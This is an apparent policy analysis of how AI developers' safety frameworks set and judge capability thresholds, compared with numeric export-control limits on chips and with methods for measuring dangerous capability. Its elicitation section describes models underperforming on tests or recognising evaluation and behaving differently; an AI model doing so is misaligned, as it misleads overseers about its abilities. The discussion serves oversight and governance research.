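# Enforcing AI developers' own capability thresholds through outside audit and licensing

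## What developers' capability thresholds are and who decides when one is crossed

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. The usual example is a model that could help someone with ordinary scientific training make a biological weapon. The developer promises to protect such a model against misuse and theft before releasing it. Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risk from frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. These frameworks include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

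METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed safety frameworks for AI developers in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine include conditions for holding back a release, eight include conditions for halting development, and all twelve include a procedure for changing the framework.

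The frameworks that set these thresholds began as voluntary documents, but California now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. The company that builds a model also writes the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results and amends the policy, all while competing with other companies. Proposals for outside audits or licensing would take some of those tasks away from the company.

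### From the threshold to the decision

Developers base a threshold on a threat model, an account of how an AI system could lead to mass harm. OpenAI tracks a danger only if the route to harm is plausible, the ability is measurable, the harm is severe, the danger is new compared with what older tools allow, and the damage is immediate or cannot be remedied. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own leaders, approves the threat models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, propose the wording. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board's members. Outsiders can read the resulting text in full, but they have less access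 to every later step.

Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and sets an alert threshold meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next assessment. When a model hits the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows them to move the alert threshold as part of that response if they judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024, saying that its most accurate tests change too often. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so outsiders have no agreed test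 to repeat. Results also depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, because a weak effort makes a model look less capable than it is.

Test scores alone seldom settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. For example, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists whom a team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, found that this conclusion rested mostly on sessions in which human testers saw the model fall short in strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice. Such sessions are a sensible way to learn about a model, but their results are hard for outsiders to check.

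The people who make the final judgment work for the developer. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind added a governance section to its framework in April 2026, but according to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the section is thin and the company still relies on internal judgment.

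Sometimes the judgment becomes public quickly. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI again decides whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching that level.

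Safeguards broadly either prevent misuse, for example by blocking dangerous requests with filters, or protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. The developer decides whether the safeguards are sufficient and whether to release the model. Requirements are often looser for use inside the company. Google DeepMind, for example, requires its measures against weapons misuse only for external release. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months that also covers some internal models. It also promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the public learned of "Model 2", an internal model the company had no plans to release, from the August 2026 Risk Report.

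In 2026, Anthropic's threshold for automated research made clear how little an outsider can verify. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its normal pace and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. At double the pace, one year brings as much progress as two normal years. For example, if computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, they would improve about 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled pace.

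Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR saw the private version and concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company had plausibly crossed its threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures; most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards "not yet". Readers could not weigh the dispute for themselves because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

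On 10 November, in an amendment to its stock market prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all. It based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two positions are compatible because the assessment covered a single model, while the announcement was about a trend. Zinner found no separate announcement of the change on the company's news or policy pages, so an investor who read the prospectus closely would have learned of it before most people who follow AI safety.

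Developers set the terms of outside review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, but it made no redactions. Its policy requires external review only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information. The trust may also request a review, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

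Anthropic can also amend the policy that sets its thresholds. It has committed to publishing each new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it need not give outsiders advance notice. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

### One threshold in three wordings

The frameworks are easiest to compare on their thresholds for help with biological weapons. The current texts are version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the latest on 2 December; version 2 of OpenAI's, which OpenAI (2026) described in May as the foundation of its approach; and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's. For Google DeepMind, the table gives the biological wording of version 3.0, as METR quotes it, and the consequences in version 3.1. "Uplift" in that wording means how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources they have.

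| Developer | Threshold | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Maintain or improve existing protections: filters, access controls, searches for ways around the filters, security controls |
| Anthropic, higher | The model can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use; share threat pathways and policy advice with policymakers |
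| OpenAI, High | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |
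| Google DeepMind | The model gives low- to medium-resourced actors uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Before external release, reduce remaining risk to an acceptable level; apply the recommended security or other security judged adequate |

The thresholds are worded similarly, but a model could cross one company's and not another's. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind compares against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its higher threshold, against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic's lower threshold requires help with deploying a weapon as well as making or obtaining one, while OpenAI's High level requires help only with creating it. None of the companies quantifies "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe scale", so two careful assessors could read the same results and disagree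 about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The consequences of crossing a threshold vary more between developers than the thresholds do. Only OpenAI commits to halting development at its upper biological level, and it can end the halt by writing a safeguard standard and meeting it. Google DeepMind may consider whether similar public models have few protections, reasoning that its own release would then add little risk. Anthropic lists its own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For novel weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not cause catastrophe with the model, which would probably take security at around the fourth level of a scale from the research organisation RAND. But its own plan promises protections at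 least as strong as those for the lower threshold.

### What the companies have changed, and why

Anthropic's first large revision, in October 2024, replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because the company now thought the abilities it had described were too modest to need the stronger safeguards. The revision also doubled the interval between full assessments from three months to six, and dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold margin in computing power. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of changes that it had broken some of these rules. One round of tests ran three days late, some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and those in one domain had not been designed to establish the margin. Anthropic explains, plausibly, that the short interval led to rushed testing and that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence,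 but both changes also made compliance easier.

Other revisions changed what the company had to guard against. In May 2025, the month it first released models with the stronger protections, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop. It argued that the main danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one hardly changed the risk. The lower weapons threshold has also narrowed since the 2025 version. It no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and it now includes a condition about catastrophic potential.

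The largest change came with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with published goals, Risk Reports and the separate column of industry recommendations. Anthropic argues that it faces a collective action problem, because if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Two conditional promises to delay remain. One applies if Anthropic has a model past the automated research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and the other if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic judges whether either condition holds, and admits that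 it will often lack the information to tell. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the policy research organisation GovAI, prefers honesty about constraints to promises a company would not keep, but warns that other developers may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI made the main revision to its safety framework on 15 April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk and would instead address them through its terms of service and by monitoring for signs of misuse. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. Releasing a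 "critical risk" model appears to conflict with the halt the framework prescribes at the Critical level.

OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted to focus more sharply on the risks that matter most and set stronger requirements for reducing them. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not state how sure it must be that safeguards work.

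Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. The latest, dated 17 April 2026, introduced "tracked capability levels", which are set below the critical levels to catch significant risks. It also permits security below the recommended level if that matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google DeepMind argues, much as Anthropic does, that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. But if each developer may measure itself against the others, one developer's lapse can lower the requirement for the rest.

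*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), accuses all three leading companies of retreating from their safety promises, or finding ways around them, within two years, but does not list the cases. The record supports the charge against Anthropic, which gave up an unconditional commitment and explained why. OpenAI dropped a risk category and loosened its rule on release, while adding requirements elsewhere. The case against Google DeepMind is weaker. Its framework leaves room for it to lower its standards if rivals do, but its latest revision mostly added coverage, and ARI identifies no promise that the company broke.

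The companies have a fair argument for keeping their policies open to revision. Anthropic wrote its first policy before anyone had much experience of testing for these dangers, and a rule that demands a poor test on a fixed date can make the assessment worse. But no one outside the company was in a position to judge whether a revision corrected the policy or weakened it, and to block any that weakened it.

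### Three questions for an enforcer

Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a question of fact, though the threshold's wording often leaves it partly to judgment. Answering it requires access to the model, the test results and, for a threshold like automated research, the company's internal records and forecasts. METR had much of that access in 2026 and still described the evidence as open to several interpretations.

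A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework. Anthropic already plans to commission a third-party review of its procedures about once a year. Such an audit can require judgment. For example, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, about 133 million conversations by The Next Web's count. But since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had allowed it to rely on access controls and monitoring for internal use and sufficiently trusted users. An auditor would have to decide whether the contractors fell under that exception and whether the substitute controls were in place.

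An adequacy assessment is an outside judgment of whether a developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. A developer can pass every compliance audit with a weak framework, and a legal duty to keep promises may tempt it to promise less. METR went some way towards an adequacy assessment when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, but it had no power to impose consequences. Anthropic writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and determined which of their safety arguments were adequate.

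## How export controls define covered items by measurable parameters

Export control officials also have to decide which technologies are dangerous, and they mostly use numerical thresholds. A control list names a type of product and sets a value for some parameter, a measurable property such as range, purity or processing speed. A product that reaches the value is a covered item, and a company needs a licence from its government to export it to certain countries. Many covered items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses.

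Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that coordinate their exports of missile technology, apply their strictest controls to any rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The weight is roughly that of a simple nuclear warhead, and the distance is militarily significant even in a small theatre of war. The maker knows both figures from its own design work. A rocket advertised with a lighter payload and a longer range is still covered if it could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres by trading range for payload.

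### From the list to the licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, maintains the US list of dual-use goods, the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code (3A090 for AI chips), a technical description, the reasons for control and any exceptions. Exporters classify their own products and can ask BIS for a ruling if they are unsure. Whether a covered item needs a licence depends on its destination. BIS also publishes how it will review licence applications, for example case by case or with a presumption of denial.

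Some covered items can be exported without a licence if the exporter meets certain conditions. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS created such an exception for less powerful AI chips. An exporter sending them to China had to notify BIS before the first shipment and wait 25 days to learn whether the agency objected.

No list can name everything a weapons programme might use, so governments add catch-all rules. These require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the government has told it, that the item is meant for a dangerous use such as making chemical weapons. In October 2022, BIS introduced an end-use rule for certain items intended for supercomputers in China.

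Catch-all rules are harder to follow than lists because the exporter has to judge the customer as well as the product. A commenter on the supercomputer rule pointed out that a Chinese computing site could be below the limit when a part arrived and later grow past it with parts from other suppliers. Exporters might then need a statement of intended use from every computing site in China, whatever its size. BIS publishes "red flags", or warning signs of a forbidden sale, and added five in 2023.

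### An agreement without inspectors

Many entries on the Commerce Control List come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. The members update the lists at a yearly meeting, usually in December, and then put the changes into national law, according to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*. They decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new entry or numerical limit. The WTO describes the decisions as politically binding, but they are not treaty obligations.

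Each state does its own licensing under the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose founding text makes the decision to allow or refuse a transfer "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Members report refusals to one another, which helps them notice a buyer who tries several countries in turn. A state must have effective export controls to join, as NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains, but the small secretariat in Vienna has no inspectors to check how members apply them afterwards.

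The need for consensus also slows updates to the lists. Hamamoto, in *Wassenaar Arrangement Under Strain*, argues that yearly agreement among 42 states has not kept pace with technology, and that the US, the EU, Japan and the UK have turned to their own controls. The history of AI chips fits this account. The US began to control them in October 2022 without waiting for Wassenaar, and BIS said a year later that it would submit its entries for the other members to adopt. The EU added some advanced computing chips to its list in September 2026. That update combined the international regimes' 2025 decisions with further commitments EU states had accepted within Wassenaar, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

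### The formula for AI chips

The US chip rule sets its main limit in total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that a chip can perform. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. AI training consists largely of such steps. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies.

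Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs 156 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The A100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same: 2 × 312 × 8 = 4,992. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by quoting the speed for a different bit length.

The October 2022 rule used an earlier version of this measure and covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, so the speed of the links between them matters. Because the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the links alone. It sold Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, a similarly slowed version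 of the faster H100. Both chips kept their originals' processing speed, which matters most for AI training.

A year later, BIS reported that some chips outside the rule could train AI models nearly as well as the covered ones. It dropped link speed from the test, so that a TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own. It also introduced a limit on performance density, which is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. The rule sorted data-centre chips into two tiers:

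| Tier | TPP | Performance density | Sale to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Lower | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait 25 days |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait 25 days |

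The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 6.0. If a manufacturer divided the same design into three smaller chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 but the same density, so it would remain in the upper tier. Dividing the design into four would lower each chip's TPP to 1,248, which falls outside the entry, though the buyer would have to link more chips together.

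Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, around the new limits. The H20's TPP is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368 and its density is about 2.9, so it fell just short of both sets of criteria for the lower tier. It had very fast memory, which is useful for running a trained model, and the 2023 entry did not limit memory speed. In April 2025, the US government still told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.

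BIS has tried to prevent this kind of design by setting several alternative limits for one product. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) reports that BIS lowered the density limit for one type of memory chip from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. BIS also added a separate limit of 3,000 vertical connections through the chip, so that a design just under one limit would still exceed another.

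### The chip rules in late 2026

The 3A090 entry still determines which chips need a licence, but since 15 January 2026 BIS has used a separate pair of limits to decide how it reviews applications for China. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS considers an application case by case if the chip has both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By the formula, the H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times that of the A100, and the MI325X has about 20,900. The TPP limit is so close to the MI325X's score that BIS seems to have set it to include products it had already decided to consider.

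The exporter must certify that supply in the US is sufficient and that it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China and Macau as to customers in the US. The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely. Before export, an independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must confirm the chip's specifications, and may do so by testing samples it chooses. This check is the closest the chip rules come to an outside audit. It is possible because TPP and memory bandwidth are properties of the chip that a second engineer can measure. The laboratory does not check how the buyer uses the chips.

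Few exports have tested these arrangements. In July 2026, the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By November, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

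Until recently, a Chinese company could also rent chips that it was not allowed to buy, as long as they were in a data centre abroad. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo.

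"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that operate as a connected whole count together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. US-headquartered companies are exempt from this requirement, subject to reporting.

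### How ordinary computers overtook their limits

The US limited computer speed long before it limited AI chips, and ordinary computers kept exceeding those limits. Until 1998, national security controls applied to computers above 260 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The government then raised the limit to 2,000 MTOPS and later raised it further. BIS admitted in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that it had repeatedly overlooked a related figure of 500 MTOPS elsewhere in the regulations.

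By 2006, raising the limit was no longer enough because the formula ranked computers badly. It counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do in bulk for sound and video, so it overstated those processors' value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. It also did not distinguish clusters of off-the-shelf processors from vector supercomputers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at once. BIS considered the vector machines much more important for national security.

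The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits. An exporter calculates it by multiplying the machine's peak speed in teraflops (trillions of operations per second) by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for others. The result is in "weighted teraflops", and BIS set the limit at 0.75. A vector machine with a peak speed of 2 teraflops scores 1.8 and exceeds the limit, while a non-vector machine with the same peak speed scores 0.6 and does not.

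Officials had considered other measures, from counting processors to including the speed of the memory or connections, but found that each was either hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than the old formula. They also considered what buyers could get elsewhere. Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts were already among the world's 500 fastest computers, and a licence requirement achieves little once buyers can build an equivalent machine in their own country.

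Changing the formula took about a year. The US proposed the new limit in April 2005, and Wassenaar members agreed to it in December. The President sent Congress the legally required report in February 2006, and the rule took effect that April.

The new limit also became outdated. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* raised it once, and a commenter on the 2022 chip rule put it at 29 weighted teraflops, soon to be 70, which is more than 90 times the 2006 limit. Officials had excluded short numbers from the formula because they inflated the scores of cheap machines, but developers train AI models largely on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so the chip rule had to count them again.

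### Model weights on the control list

In January 2025, BIS's AI Diffusion Rule created an entry, 4E091, to control AI models themselves. It covered the unpublished weights of advanced models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training compute, which is easy to measure, served as a proxy for what a model could do.

Training compute is harder for an outsider to check than a chip's speed, because a laboratory can test a chip but nobody can work out training compute from a file of weights. The evidence is in the developer's records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed policy in the EU, the US and the UK and found that regulators relied on figures reported by developers. None of the three had an independent technical means of checking them.

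A fixed limit on training compute can also become too low or too high over time. Ansari reports that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months. If that continued, a limit set at the compute of today's largest model would be a sixteenth of what the largest model used in two years, and the rule would cover many models that were no longer exceptional. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a dangerous model could stay below the limit. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel revise the limit regularly, adjusting it when a model matches earlier performance with less compute.

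BIS never put the entry into practice. After protests from industry and US allies, it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It formally removed the entry for model weights in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes. The episode shows that the government could write a licence requirement for weights, but not whether the requirement would have worked.

### What makes a parameter work

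A good parameter has the same value whoever calculates it, so a company can classify its product before shipping it and an authority can catch a false classification. The 2022 chip rule did not meet this standard because it counted "operations" without defining them, and the industry had no consistent definition. BIS accepted the criticism and developed TPP with a committee of technical advisers. Conditions about a product's purpose are easier to exploit. For example, the 2023 rule excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 if they are not "designed or marketed" for data centres, and manufacturers decide how to market their own chips.

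The measured parameter also has to reflect how dangerous the product is. A company that designs a product just below a limit has not necessarily defeated the rule, since the product is weaker than it would otherwise have been. The A800 was a problem because, even with slower links, it was nearly as useful for training as the A100.

Adding parameters can close such gaps but makes the rule harder to follow. The laboratories that test chips for China have to confirm link speed and memory capacity as well as TPP and memory bandwidth. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand even the 2022 rule, and that smaller companies would either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation.

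Developers' capability thresholds describe the danger directly, unlike limits on chip speed or training compute, but there is no standard calculation for deciding when a model has crossed one. Expressing a threshold as a number is not enough without an agreed way to calculate it. In 2026, METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the pace of AI progress had doubled, and they had no agreed formula for measuring it.

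## How well a dangerous capability can be measured

A law that attaches duties to a capability threshold needs a way to tell whether a model has crossed it. Lawmakers could use the computing power used in training, a test score, a controlled trial with people who use the model, or ratings from a panel of experts. None of these directly measures whether the model could help someone cause mass deaths, because testing that directly would be unethical.

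| Candidate | What it measures | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | A calculation from the developer's records, possible before training starts | Gains from better algorithms and data |
| Benchmark score | Share of set questions or tasks the model gets right | Some computing time, once experts have written the items | Whether a person could do the work with the model's help |
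| Uplift trial | How much better people do with the model than without it | Weeks or months, paid participants, sometimes a laboratory | More skilled users, and models released since |
| Structured expert judgment | Specialists' ratings of the model's help on a fixed scale | Days of work by scarce specialists | What a different panel would have concluded |

### Training compute

Lawmakers have so far mostly used training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In the US, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained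 mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California uses the 10^26 threshold to define a frontier model.

Developers can estimate the number of training operations in advance. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

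Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, so compute seemed a natural proxy for danger. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) objects that the executive order was a response to fears about weapons and cyberattacks, yet its threshold was the amount of computation used in training. The paper points out that Chinese companies trained strong models such as DeepSeek-R1 on chips that complied with US export controls, and that the Ukrainian military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. The Ukrainian example has little bearing on developers' thresholds, which concern general-purpose models, but the Chinese one is more relevant because it suggests that good training methods can partly make up for weaker hardware.

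Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated, sometimes quickly. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that better algorithms and cheaper chips cut the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* adds that such thresholds may push companies towards algorithms that use less compute but are less transparent. This effect is probably small, because compute is expensive and companies already have a strong reason to save it.

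Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, recommend using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it. Compute is better suited to this more modest job. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer runs some unnecessary tests. Missing a dangerous small model is a more serious error, and a regulator can reduce that risk by setting the threshold low. Someone still has to interpret the test results for the models the filter catches.

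### Benchmark scores and sampling error

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It measures danger more directly than compute does because it records something the model can do. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, tests whether a model can give practical help with difficult laboratory problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that by 2025 a leading model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it. Other benchmarks mostly test knowledge. Gupta and Reddie criticize the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark for this, arguing that a model could answer its questions correctly and still be unable to work out a usable procedure.

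Even a well-chosen benchmark gives only an estimate. Suppose a law sets the line at 50% on a test of 100 items, and a model gets 44 right. The items are a sample of all the tasks the test could have included, and a different sample might have produced a different score. The standard error, which measures this variation, is

√(0.44 × 0.56 / 100) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 34% to 54%. Because the interval includes 50%, the test cannot rule out that the model has crossed the line.

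The regulator may only need confidence in one direction, that the model is below the line. A one-sided 95% rule puts the upper limit 1.645 standard errors above the score. For this model the limit is about 52%, which is still too high. To bring it down to 50%, the test would need enough items, n, to satisfy

1.645 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / n) ≤ 0.06

A test would need about 186 items to show that a model is below the threshold if the model got 44% of them right. The number grows quickly as the score approaches the threshold, reaching roughly 1,700 items for a model that scored 48%. Few people are qualified to write test items on dangerous subjects.

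### Elicitation and hidden ability

A longer test reduces only random error. Suppose the model in this example would have scored 54% if the testers had given it better instructions and tools. Its true ability is above the line, but a longer test with the same instructions and tools would still produce a score of around 44%. With 10,000 items, the 95% interval would run from 43% to 45%, and the regulator would be almost certain, wrongly, that the model was below the line.

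Elicitation problems are common. The novices Zhang and colleagues studied often did worse with a model's help than the model did alone, so they were not getting the most out of it. MCNAIR raised a similar concern about one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which involved analysing and designing RNA sequences. The model could use one million tokens, worth about $50, while its human competitors had two to three hours of work that would normally cost $150 to $250 an hour. MCNAIR estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources and recommended that Anthropic show how the score changes with a larger budget.

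Models also refuse some dangerous requests, which lowers their scores even when they are able to do the task. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, the report it published with the model, Anthropic says several tests were prone to this problem, so it took some of the scores from an earlier version without the safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

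A model may also recognise that it is being tested and perform differently than in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned models. If a model can underperform on a test, its score is only a minimum estimate of its ability. A high score is still good evidence that the model can do the task, assuming it did not learn the answers in training, but a low score is weaker evidence that it cannot. A legal rule that treats the two as equally strong evidence will tend to miss dangerous models.

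### The burden of proof

When a measurement is this uncertain, the result can depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer must show with 95% confidence that its model is below the 50% line, the model passes the 100-item test only with a score of 41 or less. If the regulator must show with the same confidence that the model is above the line, it needs a score of at least 59. Neither side can prove its case with a score from 42 to 58, so the model that scored 44 would need the stronger safeguards under the first rule but not under the second.

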